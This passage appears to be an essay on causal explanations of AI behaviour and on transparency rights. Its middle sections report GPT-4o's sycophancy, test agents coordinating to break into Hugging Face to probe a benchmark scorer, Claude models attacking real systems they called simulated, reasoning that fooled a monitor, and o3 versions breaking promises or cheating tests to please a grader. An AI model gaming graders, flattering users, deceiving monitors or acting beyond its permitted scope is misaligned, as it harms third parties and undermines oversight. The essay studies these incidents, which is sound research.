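It is too easy, though, to explain behaviour by goals. Dennett allows that one can take the intentional stance towards a thermostat and say that it closes a switch because it "wants" the room to be at 65 degrees and "thinks" that the room is colder. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds the condition that goals are worth mentioning only when they unite behaviours that have no single mechanical explanation. An animal, for example, looks for food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells, and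 one chemical mechanism is unlikely to explain all of these behaviours and nothing else. A thermostat seems to fail this condition, because one simple mechanism explains why it closes the switch each time.

By this standard, "it tries to please the user" is a more promising account of an assistant that praises bad plans, agrees with whatever politics the user expresses and abandons correct answers when the user objects. Someone can use the phrase to summarise these behaviours without deciding whether the assistant really has desires. Dennett discusses whether having a belief is like having a virus, which is a plain fact about what is inside a person, or more like having style, which depends partly on interpretation.

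### How much people think they know

People's knowledge of causes is mostly coarse. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) reviews studies in which adults tried to explain how everyday things such as cylinder locks, flush toilets and bicycles work. They could often name only one or two correct components, and sometimes put even those together wrongly.

People also overrate this knowledge. In the best-known experiment, by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, participants first rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts, they then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. People overestimated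 their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta, so general overconfidence does not fully explain the result.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may partly be confusing the ability to use a device with an understanding of its parts. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how radio waves carry the sound. An experienced user of the over-agreeable assistant may feel that she understands what goes on inside the model because she knows that she gets blunter criticism when she presents her work as a stranger's.

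Still, she does know how to get blunt criticism. Keil notes that scientists have similar gaps in their understanding. Many researchers who use brain scanners have only a modest grasp of how the signals become images, and rely on colleagues who know more. They still make discoveries, and in fields such as medicine coarse knowledge supports successful interventions. The danger is mistaking coarse knowledge for knowledge of the mechanism. An easy precaution, based on Rozenblit and Keil's procedure, is to ask people to write down the steps.

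### Vague accounts and empty ones

A qualitative account can be vague and still have content, but it must name a change that would alter the behaviour, and some possible result must be able to show that it is wrong. "Missed payments hurt your chances" is vague but meets both conditions, since it would be false if clearing the missed payments from people's records never improved their chances. "The model considers each application as a whole" meets neither, because an applicant could not learn from it what to change, and it is consistent with any decision.

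Suppose an assistant cites a book that does not exist, an error known as a hallucination, and someone explains that it did this because it is a language model. This explanation only contrasts the language model with other systems, so it explains why the assistant invents titles and a library catalogue does not. But like "because it was trained", it cannot explain this particular answer, because the assistant's correct citations come from a language model too.

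A better candidate would be "it invents titles more often when the topic is obscure and it has no search tool." This is still vague, since it gives no rates or mechanism, but a tester could check it by asking about famous and obscure topics, with and without the tool. If the share of invented titles stayed the same, the claim would be wrong.

Explaining an AI system's behaviour by its goals can succeed or fail as a causal account, depending on how people use the explanation. Suppose a user believes that the assistant praised her plan because it aims to please her. She could submit the plan again as a rival's work and say that she hopes it is bad. An assistant that aims to please should now criticise the plan, while one that is positive about everything should still praise it. The assistant may also just repeat whatever opinion the user expresses. To distinguish this from aiming to please,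 she could write that she thinks her own plan is weak but badly wants to be wrong. An assistant that only repeats opinions should call the plan weak.

The claim becomes empty if she counts any answer as an attempt to please her, treating praise as flattery and criticism as respect for her honesty. Even if the claim passes every test, she has changed only what she appears to want, so she has learned that the answers depend on her apparent wishes, but not that the model contains anything like a desire.

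### Whether such accounts are only stories

A sceptic could say that all these accounts are just stories people tell after the event. Ylikoski's *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that the feeling of understanding often doesn't match actual understanding, and that scientists may be subject to the same illusion as everyone else. Qualitative accounts are especially open to this objection because they are easy to adjust when evidence contradicts them. If a tester claims that anxious users get more praise, and then finds no such effect in conversations about computer code, she can add "except about code", and with enough such exceptions the account will fit any result.

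The best reply is to make the predictions first. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, accepts that every explanation is incomplete and recommends tools such as preregistration, in which researchers record their predictions and methods before they collect the data. Researchers can test a supposed exception the same way. If a researcher thinks that code is exempt from flattery because anyone can run it and see whether it works, she should also expect less flattery about sums that the user can easily check, which she can test.

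Sceptics may also worry that a coarse account omits the detail that mattered. Vaassen replies that every explanation, including explanations of human decisions, omits an enormous number of details, so the question is whether people can reliably get the right answers from a coarse account in the situations where they use it. Answering this requires testing each account.

The objection does succeed against accounts that nobody has tested. For example, OpenAI's explanation of GPT-4o's flattery is still only a plausible hypothesis, although it is not empty, because it names a change that should have reduced the flattery.

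## How well qualitative accounts of language models hold up

OpenAI explained GPT-4o's flattery twice in one week. The first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the company's focus on short-term feedback and admitted that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, found this "relatively thin". He much preferred the second explanation, which reminded him of a good post-mortem after a service outage.

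The second explanation is better mainly because it is easier to prove wrong. "Too much short-term feedback" is a rough explanation that leaves out how the feedback entered the training. The later post singles out the reward signal based on users' clicks, so an engineer could remove that signal, retrain the model and see whether the flattery stops.

OpenAI took the cruder and faster step of restoring the previous version of the model. The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery, but the update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked good by itself, so OpenAI suspected the combination.

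Some invented figures show how separate tests can miss such a cause. Suppose 10% of replies are flattering before the update, 12% with only the memory change, 15% with only the new feedback signal, and 40% with both. Someone who had tested each change alone would expect about 17% from the two together. The difference is the interaction:

interaction = (both − memory only) − (feedback only − neither) = (40 − 12) − (15 − 10) = 23 percentage points

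Testing every combination of three changes takes eight versions of the model, and OpenAI listed more than three changes. The company had no results from such a comparison. Its trial with users relied partly on the same clicks that it now suspects favour agreeable answers, so the trial was likely to make a flattering model look better. OpenAI is careful in its claim about memory, saying that it made the flattery worse in some cases but that there is no evidence of a broad effect.

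### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out why. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), is one of the most detailed qualitative accounts of AI behaviour so far.

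The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. This is impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the targets. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these joined the attack.

METR concludes that the agents' main aim was to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, and that stealing answers was secondary. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct strings. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any string obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find clues about this check at Hugging Face. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not running the check, and the agents could have got full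 marks by submitting the strings.

METR had other AI agents read the transcripts of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour and classify their motives. The readers found an interest in the scorer in 97 transcripts, an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89, and a wish to help fellow agents in 21. When they had to choose one main motive for each attacker, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail and warns that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart.

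The agents' behavior is better evidence than these counts. An agent that already has the right string gains little by stealing it, so stealing answers can't easily explain why so many agents carried on. The account also implies that agents should become less active once they find nothing about the scorer. Activity did fall, but a large share of the agents had stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process had shut them down, so the fall is only weak evidence for the account.

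If researchers had told some of the agents that nobody would check their transcripts, and these agents had submitted their strings and stopped, that would have shown that the belief about the scorer made the difference. METR could not run this experiment because OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the attackers and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

METR's account also explains the agents' choice of target better than their willingness to attack it. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely stopped them. The agreed scope of METR's investigation did not include why training had produced agents like this. One researcher mentioned that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from one another, but METR could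 not follow this up. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its causes.

### What Claude models believed about their targets

Anthropic had similar incidents and changed its explanation of them within six weeks. Several Claude models were taking part in security exercises against fictional companies. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access, and they broke into real systems.

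On 30 July 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which it presented as its current understanding. The report treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

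The case that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, whose chain of thought kept calling the internet a simulation. Researchers later showed fresh copies of the same model the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised the evidence as real in only 1% of its steps. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the researchers asked the fresh copies directly, while the original model had often not addressed the question. But this doesn't explain the whole gap, because the original model had described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of its steps.

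This shows that the model's stated belief was poorly founded, but not that the belief was irrelevant to the attack. To test whether it was relevant, the researchers went back to the point just before the model committed to its most harmful plan, added signs that the system was real, and let the model continue many times. The share of replays in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

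If the attack had depended on confidence that everything was simulated, weakening that confidence should have made the attack less common. But Mythos 5 did not stop when it had good reason to suspect it was doing real harm, only when it was sure. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the system was on the public internet, the model never went ahead with the original plan, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

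The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Further signs that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against the company's system, from 69% of replays to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, mostly harmless reading of pages, and an explicit ban from the operator reduced it to zero. An unreleased research model stopped its attack in every replay when the researchers inserted the thought that its surroundings were real, and in none when the inserted thought was that the surroundings were simulated.

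The July explanation was therefore wrong about Opus 4.7, incomplete for Mythos 5 and roughly right about the research model, although that model had reached its belief by reading the evidence one-sidedly. A single account of why "Claude" attacked real systems would have hidden these differences.

The replays also have weaknesses. Each starts mid-transcript, after the model has already misbehaved, which may make further misbehaviour more likely. The researchers found an effect of this kind when they reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task. It stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% if it had taken three more steps in between. Anthropic also used language models to classify most of the results. It has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage, which seems right, because a classifier that is too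 strict or too lenient in one condition will often err the same way in the other.

Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring programs. The program flagged about 50% of the model's actions in the incident when the chain of thought was left out, but only about 1% when it was included. METR's motive counts depend on AI agents that read chains of thought, and METR noticed that these agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. METR's figures are therefore a reasonable record of what the attackers wrote about their motives, but weaker evidence of why they acted.

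### Searching for a planted objective

Nobody can look up the true cause of any of these incidents. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues built a model whose behavior had a known cause. They trained it to do whatever it believed would earn high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. The model first learned from invented documents that reward models have 52 odd preferences, such as one for chocolate in recipes. When the researchers then rewarded it for satisfying most of these preferences, it began to satisfy the rest too, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

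Four teams who knew nothing about the objective or the training then looked for anything worrying in the model and tried to explain it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective using sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and tests of behaviour. The fourth could only send the model messages, and did not find it. Four teams are too few to show how much the weights, the data and the investigators' skill each contributed. Still, the result shows that investigators can find a hidden cause without knowing in advance what it is.

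In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a follow-up from the same year, Anthropic's researchers gave the problem to AI investigators. A single investigator found the planted objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many investigators raised this to 42%. Newer models are probably better at it, but a confident report from one AI investigator is weak evidence unless someone has tested that investigator on cases with known answers.

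### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Marks and colleagues planted an objective and asked others to find it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used similar invented documents to find out what objectives models already have. A model may behave well because its developers want it to, or because it expects the grader, the automated process that scores its work, to reward good behaviour. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically, so observing their behaviour cannot distinguish them.

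The researchers therefore made the two disagree, at least in the model's beliefs. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. The first copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer another, while the second learned the reverse. Both copies then did the same programming tasks:

gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B − rate of style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A

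A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, one that follows users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero. If the first copy uses style A in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is +70 percentage points.

This is an intervention because the copies start out identical and differ only in what they have learned about who prefers what. Training on documents can alter a model in other ways too, but subtracting one copy's rate from the other's cancels any change that affects both equally. The documents described only what people and graders want, never how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

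Reversing both preferences solved a problem from the team's earlier trials. When the documents described only one party's preferences, models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same. A model might then adopt the grader's style to please users.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It identified the right party in most tests. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method. They have some independent evidence for this explanation, which could otherwise be a convenient excuse. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and separate checks showed that the training to please users had worked least well.

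They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and EU law, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to everything they read.

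The team also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
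|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An experiment supports the qualitative causal account that the late version breaks promises more readily when it believes that the grader rewards finished tasks. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, gave a similar result. These versions had no safety training, so the results do not show that the public version of o3 behaved like this. The evidence also comes from one training run, so it does not show that reinforcement learning always has this effect. The researchers had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a gap of zero in a new model could just mean that the documents had failed to convince it.

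### Grounds for trusting an account

An account deserves more trust if it correctly predicts cases that were not used to develop it. Højmark and colleagues checked their method this way on two models from Redwood Research that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by altering the tests. If the method measures how much a model cares about its grader, the cheating models should have larger gaps than the original models. In one set of short tasks, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for the first model and from 2 to 15 for the second. Redwood had separately formed the impression that the first model had learned to seek rewards more strongly than the second.

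A successful repair can also support an account, but only if it changes the supposed cause and little else. OpenAI restored its old model, which would have ended the flattery whatever had caused it. Anthropic came closer to a proper test. When training Mythos 5, it left out some exercises that teach a model to accept failure and respect limits, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. It later took a version from midway through that training and continued training it with a wider range of such exercises. The new version's reasoning averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with about 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. However, the finished model had also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions, which might itself make a model less likely to check whether a target is real.

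The evidence from Anthropic's newer models is weaker. In simulated exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Many things changed between these models, and Anthropic says it has found no single root cause of the biased reasoning. Because the exercises were simulations, a model that said so was right.

Outsiders can correct a company's account only if they see enough of the evidence. METR began with about 285 transcripts, had about 1,300 by its third visit, and revised its report substantially during that time. Until that visit, it thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was part of the name of an agent that coordinated many of the others. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that, except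 where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. METR also admits that it kept in mind, while drafting, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in, but it stands by its conclusions. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR at least eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for employees to share confidential information.

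Statements of confidence help readers most when they are attached to particular claims. OpenAI called its second explanation of the flattery an "early assessment" and said which part of it lacked evidence. Anthropic's July report warned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison, in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*. But that warning concerned differences between the incidents, and the claim that failed was about what the models believed. In September, Anthropic still said that it trusted chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience with them. Its own results are evidence against that ranking, since the edited transcripts showed what was wrong with July's explanation.

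## The case for a right to transparency and the case against

METR could investigate the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI gave METR's researchers access. If they had had a right to the evidence, OpenAI would have been obliged to share it whether or not it wanted an investigation. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) adopts the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that rights limit the discretion of individuals and institutions to prevent unacceptable results. Someone who claims a right to transparency therefore has to say who would be wronged without it and how much those people would need to know, not just show that transparency is useful.

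### Planning a life

Vaassen imagines a government that uses a program called GOV-1 to choose people for all its jobs. Applicants complete a questionnaire, and GOV-1 chooses better candidates than any team of people or rival program could. The government answers for GOV-1's mistakes, and rejected applicants can have a different system reconsider their case. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers. A student who hopes for a government job cannot tell whether to work for higher grades, spend a year abroad or keep her post in the student union. She also cannot judge how much of the rest of her life she would have to give up for the job.

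Vaassen's argument has three premises:

1. People shape their lives partly by acting on what they know about the causes of important decisions.
2. Opaque systems hide those causes from the people affected.
3. When a decision can change someone's life, hiding its causes seriously damages that person's autonomy, the ability to direct one's life by one's own goals.

The second premise follows from his definition of opacity, so the argument depends mainly on the third. He supports it by pointing out that people who do not know how to reach a goal are also less responsible for missing it.

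The student needs to know patterns that hold across many applicants, such as whether a degree is nearly always necessary, rather than the mechanism. Vaassen contrasts these with fragile patterns, such as one in which a Twitter handle without numerals raises the chances of white women with foreign law degrees by 0.02% and makes no difference to anyone else. His argument therefore supports qualitative causal accounts and publishing them in advance, because an explanation of her rejection would come too late if she had already chosen the wrong degree.

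Requiring transparency could make decisions worse, which bears directly on the third premise. Vaassen cites the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that experts who must make their reasons understandable to everyone may stop using reasons that only experts can appreciate. GOV-1 might likewise choose worse candidates if the government allowed it to use only patterns that applicants can follow. This is a good objection to banning complicated systems, but a weaker one to publishing the main patterns in a system that stays just as complicated. If GOV-1 had no such patterns, however, any simple account of it would be false, and the government would have to choose between better appointments and applicants' autonomy. Vaassen accepts that autonomy should not always take priority.

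### Whether people are any more transparent

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) review evidence that human decisions are often opaque too, and they worry that regulators hold computers to an unrealistically high standard. They think an explanation of a program's decision should resemble the explanations people give of their own actions, which mention beliefs and goals rather than brain activity. It should not describe the program's "architectural innards".

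In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill divides the double standard argument into two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a mistake to ask for more transparency from AI. Hill disputes the second premise, and the autonomy argument shows one way it fails. A hiring committee that conceals its criteria leaves the student as unable to plan as an opaque AI system does, so she has the same complaint against both. Vaassen says this is why his argument needs no double standard.

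The first premise is also doubtful. Lazar (2022) replies in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that institutions can explain their decisions without anyone reading an official's mind, by showing which procedure they followed, what evidence they used and whether they treated similar cases alike. A committee that keeps proper minutes is transparent in these respects even if its members do not fully understand themselves.

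Explaining human decisions by beliefs and goals can also leave out important influences. Vaassen gives the example of a committee whose members mark down candidates with foreign-sounding names without believing that such candidates are worse or intending to exclude them. A sincere account of what the members believed and wanted would omit what matters most to those candidates, which is that their names counted against them. Applicants assessed by a recruitment program likewise need to know which factors affect its decisions, whether or not anyone can describe those factors as the program's "reasons".

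Günther and Kasirzadeh, whom Vaassen mentions, go further and defend the double standard. They think it is sometimes right to demand more transparency from algorithms than from people. A malfunction is a plausible case. If a self-driving car brakes on an empty road because of a faulty component, investigators will learn little from being told that it "believed" there was an obstacle. They need to know how its parts work. But that is no reason for passengers to want a description of every part. The comparison with humans therefore defeats a general demand for descriptions of mechanisms, but not applicants' demand for qualitative accounts.

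### Speaking up for oneself

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers. Some teachers lost their jobs partly because of its scores and could find nobody to explain why. Their colleague Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how anyone could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain.

Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. This includes helping to shape an institution's rules, adapting one's behaviour to them, and challenging mistakes or unfair treatment. She argues that this interest is weighty when an institution has power over people that they cannot reasonably avoid. Her other premises are that opacity threatens the interest, that explanations protect it better than the alternatives do, and that institutions can provide explanations without excessive burden.

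A sceptic could question whether people need explanations, since evidence of unfairness might be enough. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for low-skilled service jobs that required personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most people with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would not have realised they had grounds to complain. They would need to know why the employer considered the test relevant, so that they could dispute it.

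Vredenburgh therefore asks for two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for having it, which helps people criticise or challenge it. A causal explanation tells people what they would generally have to do to get the result they want. It concerns outcomes in the world, such as what makes borrowers repay, rather than how one decision was made. Causal explanations alone could mislead, because an applicant might become a safer borrower in a way that the bank's model ignores. She avoids this by also requiring the institution to state its own rules.

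The premise about cost faces a dilemma. Simple explanations may be too crude to help, detailed ones may be too hard to follow, and tailoring one to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes describing the rules at a high level and providing free experts, like the caseworkers who help people claim welfare benefits. As evidence, she cites cases including an Australian system that issued debt notices to people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights and nothing for the other 13 would be treated as earning 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those in which they had no work and were entitled to benefits. Once people knew this rule, they could correct mistaken notices without a detailed explanation of their own case.

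The Australian rule was simple, but a simple description of a very complicated model may be inaccurate. Vredenburgh responds by making the duty depend on the stakes. Institutions should not use an opaque procedure to impose serious harms or withhold entitlements if people have no chance to learn how to comply with it. When institutions distribute benefits, such as places in a competition for jobs, rougher explanations may be enough, as long as all competitors are equally well informed.

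Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that there is such a right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. According to a summary by MINT Research, they find a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Vredenburgh's limits on the right partly answer the last two objections. The objection that the right is unnecessary is harder to answer, because a good appeals body could correct a wrong decision without explaining the original one. But a person still has to decide whether an appeal is worthwhile, and winning it does not help her prepare for the next decision. An appeals body can therefore replace some explanations of single decisions, but not a public account of the factors that usually affect them.

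### Power over a community

Lazar's argument starts from the power companies hold, not from the interests of the person affected. Northpointe sells COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will offend again. Lazar observes that its chief executive could tell the engineers to adopt a different measure of fairness and so influence bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions, which no judge could do. Companies that moderate online speech also set and enforce rules for large numbers of people, and Lazar counts both kinds of power as governing.

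Lazar argues that governing power is legitimate only if those who hold it follow proper procedures and have the authority to use it. The community must be able to find out whether they do, which is possible only if they can explain how they make decisions. To support the claim that the community must be able to find out, Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to appoint 100 litter constables in secret and keeps no record of the choice. The next day a stranger claims to be a constable and orders someone to pick up litter. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority, because nobody can check the stranger's claim.

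On this view, institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community and only partly to the person whose case they decided. They need not explain every decision, but they must be able to explain how the system works in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can use. Lazar explicitly does not ask for detailed technical explanations. Citizens need to know which rules the system applies, what data it learned from, whether small changes in the input would reverse its decisions, and who is responsible. This information is partly a qualitative causal account and partly about the institution.

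Lazar does see some value in deeper understanding. He compares a community that relies on models nobody understands to a person who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. Such a person seems less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices for reasons. But Lazar claims only that opaque models make a community less self-determining than it could be. This is a reason to prefer understandable models, but not enough to establish a right to them.

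### Reasons and causes

One can accept that people in power must justify their decisions and still doubt that citizens need to know what caused those decisions. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò propose that institutions publish an algorithm's purpose and how well it achieves that purpose. They consider an institution's decisions justified if the purpose is justifiable and the institution uses the algorithm consistently, including some decisions that rest on mistaken predictions.

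Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, applies a similar idea to credit scoring. He distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from how they justify it afterwards. A judge's moods and intuitions may affect a verdict, but the written judgment contains facts, legal provisions and an argument, and nobody expects it to include a record of the judge's brain activity. A judge also cannot justify a ruling just by saying that an expert witness had decided. Similarly, Górski thinks a bank should not answer an applicant by pointing to a credit score.

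He is right that technical explanations often fail the public. A bank might say that income carries half the weight in its model, even though an applicant's credit history decided her case. In earlier research by Górski and a colleague, people shown passages that a program had marked as important were unsure how to interpret them. A post on Verfassungsblog similarly recommends keeping the existing human standard for administrative decisions, so that people can question an agency in ordinary language and the agency remains fully responsible for its answer.

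But a justification can be sound and still conceal the real reason for a decision. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant because of her neighbourhood, and an employee then finds a missed payment in her file. The refusal letter cites the missed payment, which is accurate and would be a legitimate ground for refusal. She pays what she owes and applies again, but the model refuses her again because of her neighbourhood. The letter justified the first refusal without explaining what caused it, and so hid possible discrimination.

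Lazar similarly distinguishes justification from explanation. A mere justification shows that a decision was permissible, but not how the institution reached it or whether it had the authority to make it. He adds that people may need an explanation most when a decision had no justification. Górski also wants applicants to receive information they can act on. The letter about the missed payment does not meet that standard, which requires a bank to cite reasons that made a difference to the decision.

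The two requirements complement each other. "The bank refused you because you are 60" might be true without justifying the refusal. The objection shows that a right to causal information is not enough for fair treatment, and that most applicants should not be sent formulas and weights. Applicants still need a true statement of which factors mattered.

### Checking those who decide

In economics, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. A homeowner who hires a builder usually can't tell whether the work behind the walls was done carefully, so the builder may be tempted to do it badly. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) see the same problem in automated decisions. The public is the principal, and the organisations that design or use the systems are its agents. Their interests differ from the public's, and secrecy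 prevents the public from noticing when they put their own interests first. Disclosure is therefore a way to keep them in check.

Agents may concentrate on mistakes that would embarrass them. Suppose two programs each review 1,000 benefit claims for fraud, and each makes 50 mistakes:

| Program | Frauds missed | Honest people accused |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 |
| B | 5 | 45 |

Both are right 95% of the time, but an agency that fears headlines about fraud may prefer B. The public can detect this preference only if the agency publishes the rates of the two kinds of error separately. If one kind is much more common than the other, or if the rates differ greatly between social groups, Cofone and Strandburg would presume that the agency should disclose more, unless it can justify the pattern. Publishing error rates reveals little about how the program works, so it does not raise the usual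 worries about trade secrets and cheating.

Error figures do not include unnecessary detentions. Lazar points out that when a program predicts that a defendant will be rearrested and a judge detains them, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. In such cases the public also needs to know which factors raise the score, so that it can judge whether they are good grounds for detention.

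The premise that decision-makers are the public's agents is convincing for governments but less obvious for private lenders, which also answer to shareholders. Cofone and Strandburg reply that some laws, such as those against discrimination, give private firms public duties and so make them the public's agents for certain purposes. The argument is weaker where no such duty exists, because it cannot by itself establish that the law should create one.

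Ananny and Crawford question whether disclosure gives people control. People may see exactly what a powerful organisation is doing and still be unable to change it. A homeowner who discovers bad work behind the wall gains little if she can neither withhold payment nor sue. Vredenburgh agrees that someone who lost a benefit cannot use an explanation to overturn the decision unless there is an appeals process. This objection applies equally to disclosing mechanisms and to giving qualitative accounts. It shows that transparency does not guarantee control, but people with the power to appeal a decision or dismiss an official still need information to use that power well. A government with a limited budget might reasonably spend it on appeals before it pays for more detailed explanations.

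Krishnan raised a different doubt in 2020, arguing that interpretability matters only as a means to other aims, such as preventing discrimination, and that there are often other ways to achieve them. Cofone and Strandburg similarly accept that reining in a self-serving decision-maker does not always require a detailed understanding of the algorithm. An auditor can test a lender for discrimination by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

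This is a strong objection to a general duty to reveal mechanisms. However, the auditor's test is also a causal experiment. If the bank approves one application and refuses another that differs only in the name, the auditor has learned that the name made a difference, which is a qualitative causal account. The student who wants to work for the government cannot achieve her aim without such an account either, because planning her career around GOV-1's decisions partly means knowing what affects them.

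### Failures that tests may miss

Safety is the best reason to look inside a model. Some failures would do so much harm that developers should discover the risk before release. Behavioural tests may miss it, because a model that seeks only its grader's approval can pass the same tests as one that follows its developers' wishes. Someone therefore needs to know what causes the good behaviour.

The audit of the model with a planted objective provides some evidence, since only the teams with the weights and training data succeeded. Lazar adds that nobody can predict which new abilities will appear as models grow, so a developer may not know what to test for.

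London objected in 2019 that doctors use many treatments whose mechanisms nobody fully understands. Most patients would choose a treatment that has been proved to work better over one that experts can explain. If careful trials are enough to justify using a drug, they might also be enough to justify using an AI system.

Lazar replies that the medical case is special because researchers can verify the results in controlled trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients usually want the same outcome. Organisations that use computers to exercise power often meet none of these conditions. He also says that accuracy is not all that matters, since people have reason to remove even a wise and kind dictator.

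Trials can also be less reliable evidence of safety for AI models than for drugs. A pill has the same chemistry in a trial as at home, but a model that behaves well because it predicts a reward from a grader might pass a trial and behave differently elsewhere. More trials of the same kind would not help, because they would also measure how the model behaves when it predicts a reward.

London's example also gives considerable support to the demand for causal knowledge. In a randomised trial, researchers intervene by giving the treatment to some patients and not to others. They learn that the drug makes a difference, whether it helps or harms, and often for whom. Doctors then know which patients should avoid it and which other drugs interfere with it. They don't know the mechanism, but they have a well-tested qualitative causal account, so they know more than a developer who can say only that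 a model scored well on average.

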